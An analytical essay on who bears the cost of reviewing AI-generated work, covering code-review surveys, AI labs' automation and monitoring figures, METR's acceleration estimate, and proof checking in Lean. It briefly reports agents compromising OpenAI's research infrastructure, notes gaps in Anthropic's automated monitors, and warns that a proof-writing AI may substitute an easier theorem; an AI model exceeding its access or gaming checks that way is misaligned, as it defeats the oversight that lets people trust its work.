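An author who uses an agent saves time on writing, but someone still has to establish what the change is for, whether it works and who will maintain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Most of the extra review effort these practitioners described arose when the author had not done this work. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the missing explanation, testing and ownership, which the reviewer has to make up for.

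The respondents were willing to review AI-written code if the change was limited in scope, came with a reason and with evidence beyond the automated tests, and had an author who answered questions and would maintain the code after it was merged. Otherwise they were more likely to postpone the review, pass it to someone else or reject the change. These findings come from a questionnaire, so they show what reviewers say they do and don't measure the hours involved.

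Authors who save a little time by not explaining their changes can cause a large delay for everyone else. Suppose a reviewer receives 7 pull requests a day and needs 48 minutes for each, so she has time for 10. If she needs 12 more minutes to work out what each unexplained change does, her capacity falls to 8 a day, and the average time in review triples from a third of a day to a full day.

Measurements of the extra work differ. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds at their company, although reviewers there wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes. Reviewers at a company can ask the author in person, and the author will usually still be there next month, whereas volunteer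 maintainers may get code from strangers who never reply.

Some projects now restrict what they accept. Xu and colleagues describe how cURL, an open-source program for transferring data, ended its reward scheme for reports of security flaws in January 2026 after low-quality AI-written reports had taken up much of its maintainers' time. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories they examined. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

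Such rules return some of the work to the author before a change enters the queue, but protecting reviewers may make it harder for newcomers to contribute. Afroz and colleagues, in a study cited by Rahman and colleagues, estimated that AI-generated contributions lowered the merge rate for one-time contributors by 18% across 294 repositories.

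## Research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic (which develops the Claude models) and Google DeepMind all use AI agents to build their next models. In autumn 2026, each company released figures on how much of this research its agents do or how often people have to step in. The companies chose what to measure, and few of the figures are in hours.

### Agent workdays at OpenAI

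In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. By October, agents averaged 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

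Running time measures only activity, since an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as many hours as one that spends the night solving the problem. But the figures do suggest a limit on how closely people can follow the work. October's 5.7 workdays came to about 46 agent hours a day, so a researcher who did nothing but check them for eight hours would have had about 10 minutes for each agent hour. At the August ratio, she would have had 19 minutes. The Rundown AI also reports that over two thirds of researchers averaged four or more agents working in parallel at the busiest point of their day. They probably couldn't watch each one continuously.

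### How often OpenAI's agents succeed without help

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI system classify the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and look for evidence of whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The agents might have completed some of these without help. The report counts interventions but doesn't give their length, so a one-line correction counts the same as an hour of debugging.

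OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the records don't make clear whether an agent succeeded, a researcher may also need a long time to find out. The published rates may therefore describe the work that is easiest to review.

The November report estimates the share of tasks that agents completed without any intervention. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that the human hours are also estimates.

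A success rate limits how much time a researcher can afford to spend on review. Suppose she gives a task to an agent, checks the result and does the whole task herself if it is wrong. She saves time only if

instructing and checking time < success rate × time to do the task herself

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March | Success without help, October | Longest worthwhile check, March | Longest worthwhile check, October |
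|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 6 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

*The success rates are OpenAI's for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours. The last two columns are calculated for the middle of each range and include the time to instruct the agent.*

In OpenAI's GDPval study, reviewing a piece of work took 27% as long as producing it. If the same were true of research tasks, agents would have slowed the researcher down in March, with speedup factors of 0.96 on the shorter tasks and 0.88 on the longer ones. By October, they would have saved time, with factors of 1.23 and 1.09. These numbers are probably too low for researchers who correct an agent and let it continue instead of redoing the task, and too high for anyone who fails to notice that a result is wrong.

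The rise in success rates could come from a change in the mix of tasks rather than from better agents. The mix did change between March and October, and The Rundown AI points out that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and the agents never improved, increasing the share of monitoring tasks from a fifth to two fifths would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 47%. OpenAI's September report shows that researchers had begun to use agents much more for monitoring, although OpenAI measured this by the amount of text the agents produced and didn't separate tasks by length.

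A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. Those users are customers, not OpenAI's researchers, but anyone who starts to delegate harder work can see more failures even as the agents get better. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can still differ in difficulty.

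### What the agents changed for researchers

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as a full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests on opinions about a hypothetical trade and doesn't measure how respondents divide their time between their own research and reading agents' output. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed also complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgement. Poor work takes up review time without adding a result, because someone has to read it before rejecting it.

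Agents at OpenAI seem to have reduced the time researchers spend waiting for help from colleagues. Researchers used to bring technical problems to other teams in a shared channel or during office hours. Posts in the channel have declined, several teams have seen fewer people at their office hours, and one team has dropped the sessions to work on other improvements. A researcher whose agent repairs a broken experiment no longer waits for a colleague, and the colleague has more time for other work. This is evidence that automation can remove delays between people as well as add them, although OpenAI doesn't report how long the waits were.

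Few researchers delegate the choice of what to work on. High-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output in August, and people still decided which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, in line with Amdahl's argument.

### Anthropic's measures of AI-led work

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how people and programs oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work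 ran entirely without people.

IT之家's news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic calculated that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated it for automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 4 meant that Claude led the work, and level 5 would have meant that no human was involved. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI. The 26% is weighted by human working time, so a long task counts for more than a short one. Since Claude rated its own involvement, an error in how it judges autonomy would affect all of these results.

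Even if people spent no time on the 26% of the research that Claude led, the research would be only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast. In practice, the 26% still takes some human time, and the index doesn't measure how much. At level 4, a supervisor could read one line or spend a day retracing the analysis.

Some of that supervision happens at blocking checkpoints. In an example from Anthropic, Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The pipeline stays out of service until the engineer answers.

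Anthropic, however, relies on programs to check most agent actions. A monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 20,000. Even at one second per decision, human approval would have required about 1,700 people working full time that month. Another system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. At an hour each, those reviews would take little more than one full-time reviewer. Spending 15 minutes on every flagged transcript would take more than 600.

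This is triggered review at a very large scale, and most of the work never waits for a person. How well it protects the company depends on whether the worst cases are among the 50. The number of blocked actions doesn't show this, because it includes false alarms and omits whatever the system missed. A test with planted violations, like the one recommended earlier for approval queues, would give a better estimate.

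People still review code as well, and The Decoder reports that this review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but cautioned that this overstated the gain in productivity. If engineers used to spend 10% of their time on review and still took as long over each line, reviewing eight times as much code would take up 80% of their old working hours. To avoid that, they would have to read faster, read less or leave part of the review to AI.

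### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of one of these companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

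The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, the index measures only how well the models do on tasks with clear goals and answers, and progress on open-ended research may be slower.

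The estimate also depends on METR's choices in analysing the data. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies'. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

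METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration, but the study had no control group. Readers also can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

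Anthropic's estimate was similar, but the company presented it differently. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

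Anthropic reached METR's estimated pace of 1.9 with all its reviews in place. The reviews didn't prevent a large acceleration, but the index doesn't measure how much faster the company would have moved without them. If waiting for reviewers accounted for 5% of the time it takes to improve a model, removing the waits would raise the figure to 2.0; if it accounted for 20%, to 2.4. Both figures lie well within METR's confidence interval, so even a substantial delay from review would be too small to detect this way.

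METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year. This is consistent with the report that code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because a bottleneck can slow a company without stopping it.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

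About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. A change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that a person half rewrote, so the labour saved could be very large or small. If every change used to take four hours, and the 88% now need five minutes of a person's time each while the rest need none, people spend about one fiftieth of the old time on code. If the 88% need three hours each, people still spend two thirds of the old time. The figure also doesn't cover approval of finished changes, so some of the other 12% may still have waited for a reviewer.

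A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, gave a more optimistic account. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true. AI may have started to make a measurable difference only after the October analysis, or it may have contributed to each new model while further improvements became harder to find, so that the overall pace stayed the same. The October finding is stronger evidence about the period it covers, because it rests on an index tracked over time, while the November statement is an executive's judgement in an interview.

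Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work weighted by human time, Google's 88% is a share of code changes, and OpenAI's 46% is a share of delegated tasks of a certain length. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use different indexes, so the difference between them doesn't show that Google's people review more.

### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI in effect put a checkpoint in front of much of its research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release.

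For those models, this was a blocking checkpoint. The company used the time to strengthen and test the research environments and extend its monitoring. Some other work resumed under stronger controls during the pause. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing that went to Astra, the most advanced class of models, was meant to test the new safety and security measures as part of the review.

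On August 7, after preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks, OpenAI added a second restriction that required its researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

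Together, these percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. Total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers responded much as a team does when it has its agents work on another project while the first waits for approval.

However, computing use is a poor measure of how much the restriction set back research. If the most important experiments needed Astra, researchers may have used the computers that week for work they would not otherwise have chosen. If they already had useful experiments on smaller models queued, the company may have lost very little. The figures also cover only one week of reinforcement learning and leave out the hours staff spent rebuilding their workflows. OpenAI doesn't report how many days the restrictions added to the development of its next model.

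If a two-week pause stopped all progress at a laboratory working at twice its old pace, the speedup over a year would fall from 2 to 1.92. The lost progress would have taken four weeks at the old pace, since a pause of fixed length loses more progress when research is faster. If the laboratory released six models a year and paused for two weeks before each, the speedup would fall to 1.54. The reallocation of computing suggests that the real loss would be smaller wherever other research could continue.

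The benefit is harder to estimate. OpenAI has described the problem that led to the pause and the safeguards it added, but it can't know how many further incidents those safeguards prevented. Under the rule for when a checkpoint is worthwhile, a two-week delay for a model with dangerous abilities could be justified even if such delays rarely prevent harm.

### Separating review from other limits

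Of these cases, only OpenAI's summer restrictions involve a check with a known start and a measured effect on the work. Even that measurement combines the effect of waiting for safeguards with that of having to use less convenient systems afterwards. The figures for the other cases combine review with at least one other limit on research.

Computing is the hardest of these to separate out at OpenAI. In August, its researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. They were using more agents, but they also had far more computing. When a training run has to wait for free processors, a reviewer can read the plan without delaying anything. If more processors become available, the run no longer has to wait for them, and the same review delays the run.

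Judgement is hard to separate from review because people often do both at once. A researcher who rejects an agent's result may be catching a mistake, or she may be deciding that a correct result isn't worth pursuing. OpenAI's count of interventions could include both. Better automatic checks would reduce the need for the first kind of intervention, but not for the second. Interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The way people and AI divide the work of judgement may therefore also be changing.

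Coordination delays look like review delays in a log. A finished change may wait for approval because nobody has read it, or because another team has to release its own part first. Anthropic's index records who led a task, and Google's percentage records whether a person took part, but neither records why work was delayed.

Outside evidence can't fill these gaps yet. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. METR had much better access at Anthropic but could publish only part of what it learned.

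The missing data matter because two laboratories could report the same number of agent workdays, the same success rate and the same progress on an index, yet lose different amounts of time to human review. Suppose each takes eight weeks to improve a model. In one, work stops for two of those weeks to wait for reviewers, so removing the waits would make it a third faster. In the other, reviewers take just as long but do all their reading during training runs, so removing the reviews would save no time. Telling the two apart would require records of when each piece of work stopped for a person, when it resumed and whether it could have continued without an answer.

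## Checking AI results in laboratory science and mathematics

Outside the AI companies, most of the evidence on how long people spend checking AI's work comes from surveys of scientists. The checking differs between fields. A biologist may need weeks of laboratory work to test an AI's prediction, while a mathematician can sometimes have a program check a proof.

### Seven hours saved, less the checking

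Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in *AI in Science*, a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. In an interview with Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu said that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking AI output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. On average, then, checking took at least 16% of the time saved.

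It isn't clear whether the seven hours saved already exclude time spent checking. If they don't, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking keeps 5.25 hours. However, Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes the seven hours as the average among researchers who reported net savings. If those researchers had already subtracted a quarter of the total for checking, AI initially saved them about 9.3 hours.

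| Share of the saving spent on checking | Hours left, if the seven hours include checking | Hours saved before checking, if the seven hours exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 25% | 5.25 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 14 |

*Calculated from the reported average of seven hours a week.*

On either reading, checking reduces the gain but does not eliminate it. A scientist who does 40 hours' worth of work in 33 hours saves 7 hours and works 1.21 times as fast as before. If the true saving is 5.25 hours, the scientist works 1.15 times as fast.

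Such answers are good evidence that checking is a common burden. Even if many respondents misjudged their time, it would be surprising if most checked almost nothing. The hours are much less reliable, because respondents had to estimate how long their week would have taken without AI and then what fraction of the difference went to checking. Suppose a scientist spends 1.75 hours a week checking and believes that AI saves her seven hours. She will report that checking takes a quarter of the saving. If AI really saves her four hours, checking takes 44% of it.

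Hall also notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The published figures cover the time spent checking but not the errors found, so nobody can tell from them whether the checking was worthwhile.

### What a follow-up message measures

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages in OpenAI's records from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a news report on the study, the rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, followed by research software and the analysis of evidence and theory, both at 34%.

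A follow-up message is only a rough sign that someone reviewed the output. A scientist may spend 20 minutes comparing an answer with her data, find nothing wrong and send no message, so a count of follow-ups misses her review. The count also includes messages that may involve no human review, such as requests to shorten a paragraph or to have ChatGPT do the checking. It doesn't show how long any review took.

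The follow-ups probably aren't all about style, though. Within the same kind of task, Liao and colleagues found more follow-ups when a request needed greater scientific expertise. According to 智东西, the most commonly named difficulty in an accompanying survey was the time needed to check and correct output, which 45.4% of respondents cited.

The same respondents estimated that work of equal quality would take about 1.9 times as long without AI. This can be consistent with a saving of only seven hours a week if the factor applies just to the hours a scientist spends working with AI, because about eight such hours a week are enough to save seven.

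*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) relays criticism of the study that first appeared in *Nature*. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. All the participants had signed up for a plan that gave them ChatGPT. To protect their privacy, OpenAI used software to sort the messages, and no person read them to check the sorting.

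### Review, experiments and approvals

Some of the checking time in Google's survey went to laboratory work. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports from an interview with Codreanu that verification in mathematics or computer science means reviewing a proof or code. In health and the life sciences, it means testing in a laboratory, such as running an experiment to check an AI's prediction of what a protein does. Scientists in those fields reported spending a larger share of their saved time on validation than scientists in any other field.

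Faster responses from reviewers or more reviewers don't shorten an experiment, but better equipment may. Its duration counts as machine time in the speedup formula, even if people carry it out by hand. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be too expensive for many researchers.

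Institutional approvals are a separate delay. Blekhman lists ethics approval for research on people, approval for animal experiments, biosafety approval for work with pathogens, and permission to use protected genetic data, all of which take many months. The people who grant these approvals decide whether a project may go ahead, not whether an AI's result is correct. Most such projects also needed approval before AI, so this delay usually belongs in the project's duration both with and without AI.

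The drug-discovery startup Capable, whose laboratory goes from drug design to data in 24 hours, shows how the three delays compare. Only one of the platform's six parts uses AI to design drugs. The others are computing infrastructure, rapid synthesis, quality control, tests on cells and tests on mice. Capable removed most of the institutional delay from the 24 hours by getting approvals in advance and building its own facility for animal experiments. It is now hiring engineers to connect the laboratory's robots, to shorten the physical work that remains.

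The comparison would change if individual experiments had to wait for approval. The table uses the 4.5-hour review from the earlier example and a wait of 50 days, the shortest average wait for ethics approval that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite.

| Delay added | 100 experiments of 24 hours each | 100 experiments of 30 days each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 3,000 days |
| A 4.5-hour review of each experiment | 119 days | 3,019 days |
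| One 50-day approval for the whole series | 150 days | 3,050 days |
| A 50-day approval for each experiment | 5,100 days | 8,000 days |

*Experiments run one after another, counting nights and weekends.*

Physical work takes up most of the time unless every experiment needs its own approval. In that case, approvals take up 98% of the fast laboratory's time and about 63% of the slow one's. Human review is the smallest delay in every case. A single approval for the whole series adds 12 hours per experiment at the fast laboratory, and the series would have to include about 270 experiments before approval added less time per experiment than review.

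The 24-hour figure comes from Capable itself, and few laboratories work that fast. Breeding mice with a particular genetic change takes many months, and some disease models produce no useful results until the animals have aged. A laboratory running experiments that long could review every result thoroughly while adding little to the total time.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

If AI speeds up the search for ideas but not the experiments, untested ideas pile up at the laboratory, just as pull requests pile up for a reviewer. In Google's survey, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection, and the share was closer to a third among physical scientists and engineers.

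A backlog of hypotheses does less harm than a backlog of finished work because nobody has to test every idea. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments a year still runs 100 when the list of ideas doubles. The longer list helps if somebody can pick out the better ideas. Suppose 10% of the ideas are right. A laboratory that tests 100 at random confirms about 10 a year. If an expert spends 150 hours reviewing 300 ideas, half an hour on each, and 20% of the 100 she chooses are right, the laboratory confirms 20 with the same number of experiments.

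This is the strongest case for human review in laboratory science, because the check comes just before the most expensive stage. The review's value depends on whether the expert, or the AI that ranks the ideas, can tell good ideas from bad. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay proposed a way to test this for Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin ranks its candidate treatments before the laboratory tests them. If the laboratory added two or three low-ranked candidates to every batch of tests, it could compare how often they succeed with how often the top-ranked ones do. If both groups succeed equally often, the ranking isn't worth the time it takes.

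Codreanu told Gamble that the survey didn't examine the quality of the ideas in the growing backlogs, although he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If the extra ideas are mostly small variations on known results, a longer list gives the expert little more to choose from.

Funders and companies now treat testing as the main limit. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says experimental validation is still expensive and slow.

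### What a proof checker verifies

Scientists seem to expect more from AI in fields where they can check results on a computer. OpenAI asked survey respondents to imagine a major discovery that would take ten years without AI. 智东西 reports that 31% of those in mathematics and statistics expected AI to cut this to less than three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering. Only about 250 people answered, so the groups were small.

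Mathematicians can check proofs with a program such as Lean, called a proof checker, which has no equivalent in laboratory science. The author, who may be an AI system, writes the definitions, the theorem statement and the proof as code in a formal language. Lean then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not. Lean checks the whole argument, whereas the automatic checks that Amazon and Meta run before training a model catch only certain faults in the code.

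When Lean has checked a proof, a person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions but can skip the proof itself. If a referee needs two hours for each page of a 50-page proof and three hours for the formal statement, Lean cuts the human check from 100 hours to three. With a proof ten times as long, the check would still take three hours. If Lean's shared library lacks some of the definitions the theorem needs, somebody has to write and check those too, which can take much longer.

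A human needs to read the theorem statement because Lean can't check whether it matches what the author meant to prove. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) gives a short example in which the code states that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. Lean flags a faulty step on line 14 of the proof, but if the author had written "whole number" instead of "fraction", Lean would accept a correct proof of a far weaker theorem than the one intended.

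A reader checking a statement written in Lean has to look for mistakes that make it easier to prove. A mistake that makes the statement false does little harm, because no valid proof exists and Lean will reject every attempt. The check matters more when an AI system writes the code, since a system trained to get its proofs accepted may substitute an easier statement.

What an AI-written proof establishes can depend heavily on a few definitions. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, both with versions for Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Computers can calculate determinants of large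 tables quickly, but the theorem states that calculating permanents using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

Anyone relying on the Lean version has to confirm that the code defines the permanent correctly, counts operations in the usual way and allows every method the theorem is supposed to rule out. If the definition of a method accidentally allowed only additions, the theorem would be trivial, because additions alone cannot produce a product such as ad. Lean would still accept the proof. An expert can check these definitions without following the argument that took researchers nearly half a century to find.

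Lean also can't check whether a result matters, and it would accept a proof of a useless statement. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026). That judgement requires knowing what other researchers have tried and what the theorem makes possible.

Some mathematicians want to follow the argument as well. Benjamin Friedman, the postdoctoral researcher who wrote the article in Proofs and Prompts, believes theorems verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it. Mathematicians can do this kind of reading after others have begun to use the theorem, so it need not delay anyone.

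### OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers

Most AI-written mathematics comes with less checking than the VP ≠ VNP result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result. The next day, the company withdrew three of the papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper.

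Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45% of papers came with Lean code. The three withdrawn papers had none. Human readers easily overlook slips such as a wrong sign, which Lean catches if the code covers that step.

Three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, all because of one mistake. This is not the error rate, because it includes only errors that somebody found within a day. The withdrawals suggest that a reviewer with little time should start with papers that others depend on. If two papers depend on a third, an error in the third means withdrawing all three, so checking it is worth about three times as much as checking a paper that stands alone.

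The release also shows that AI can produce mathematics faster than people can check it. A referee needs perhaps 4 to 8 hours for an ordinary journal paper, as the first section described. At that rate, reading all 722 papers carefully once would take 2,900 to 5,800 hours, or about one and a half to three years of full-time work, and difficult proofs can take far longer. The models needed about 2,200 hours if every paper counts as one result, and many models can work at the same time.

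OpenAI published the papers in a public repository with a procedure for revising them, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mathematicians outside OpenAI could therefore read them after publication, much like reviewers at a non-blocking checkpoint. If a paper is withdrawn after one day, its error does little harm because hardly anyone will have built on it. An error that takes a year to surface could waste months of other people's work. Reviewing papers after publication also leaves much of the checking to readers OpenAI doesn't pay.

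The remaining papers come with Lean code, but the code doesn't always cover the main theorem. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by the mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in around 38 of 290 cases, or 13%. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results.

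Someone can find such gaps by comparing the statement in the code with the one in the paper. At half an hour each, 290 comparisons would take 145 hours, less than a month of one expert's time. Other tests are partly automatic. Lean lets an author use a placeholder for a missing part of a proof or add an unproved assumption, and a simple command lists the assumptions behind a theorem. Xena notes that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody has yet run the necessary tests systematically. Lean has also had an error that could have let a false proof through, but a rare fault in Lean seems a much smaller risk than a statement that nobody has compared with the paper.

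OpenAI worked differently on an earlier and much smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People and the model turned each solution into a paper together, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of every argument. Finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's prices, or about $200 each. Two hours of a mathematician's time at $100 an hour costs the same, so even a short human check probably cost more than finding the proof. OpenAI doesn't report how long its staff spent on the papers.

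### Too many papers to screen

Few papers come with a formal proof, and someone has to decide which are worth reading. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and the moderators who screen them were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

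arXiv's moderators don't referee papers, but even at five minutes per paper, September's submissions would take about 3,400 hours, the monthly working time of 21 people. If arXiv can't find more moderators, it has to let the queue grow, screen less carefully or accept fewer submissions. A software team faces the same choices when its agents write more code than people can review.

The limit hasn't reduced total submissions so far. They rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). A limit per person leaves plenty of room for growth, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach October's figure, and co-authors can take turns submitting. The limit does stop one person with an automated pipeline from flooding the moderators, because at two papers a month,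 a single submitter would need 30 years to post as many papers as OpenAI released in one day.

Journals face the same shortage of readers, and some referees now use AI to keep up. Xu reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. An AI referee could save reading time if it reliably picked out the papers that need a human. arXiv's limit, by contrast, applies equally to thin papers and carefully checked ones, so a mathematician who finishes three sound proofs in a month has to hold one back.

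## A randomized trial of whether human reviewers improve AI work

Reviewers can make good work worse, but the calculations so far assume that at worst they miss an error. Ali Merali of Yale found signs of this harm in a randomized trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with or without AI. Output from the strongest models scored above 6 out of 7 without human involvement. Work by people who used AI scored about 4.35, however strong their model was.

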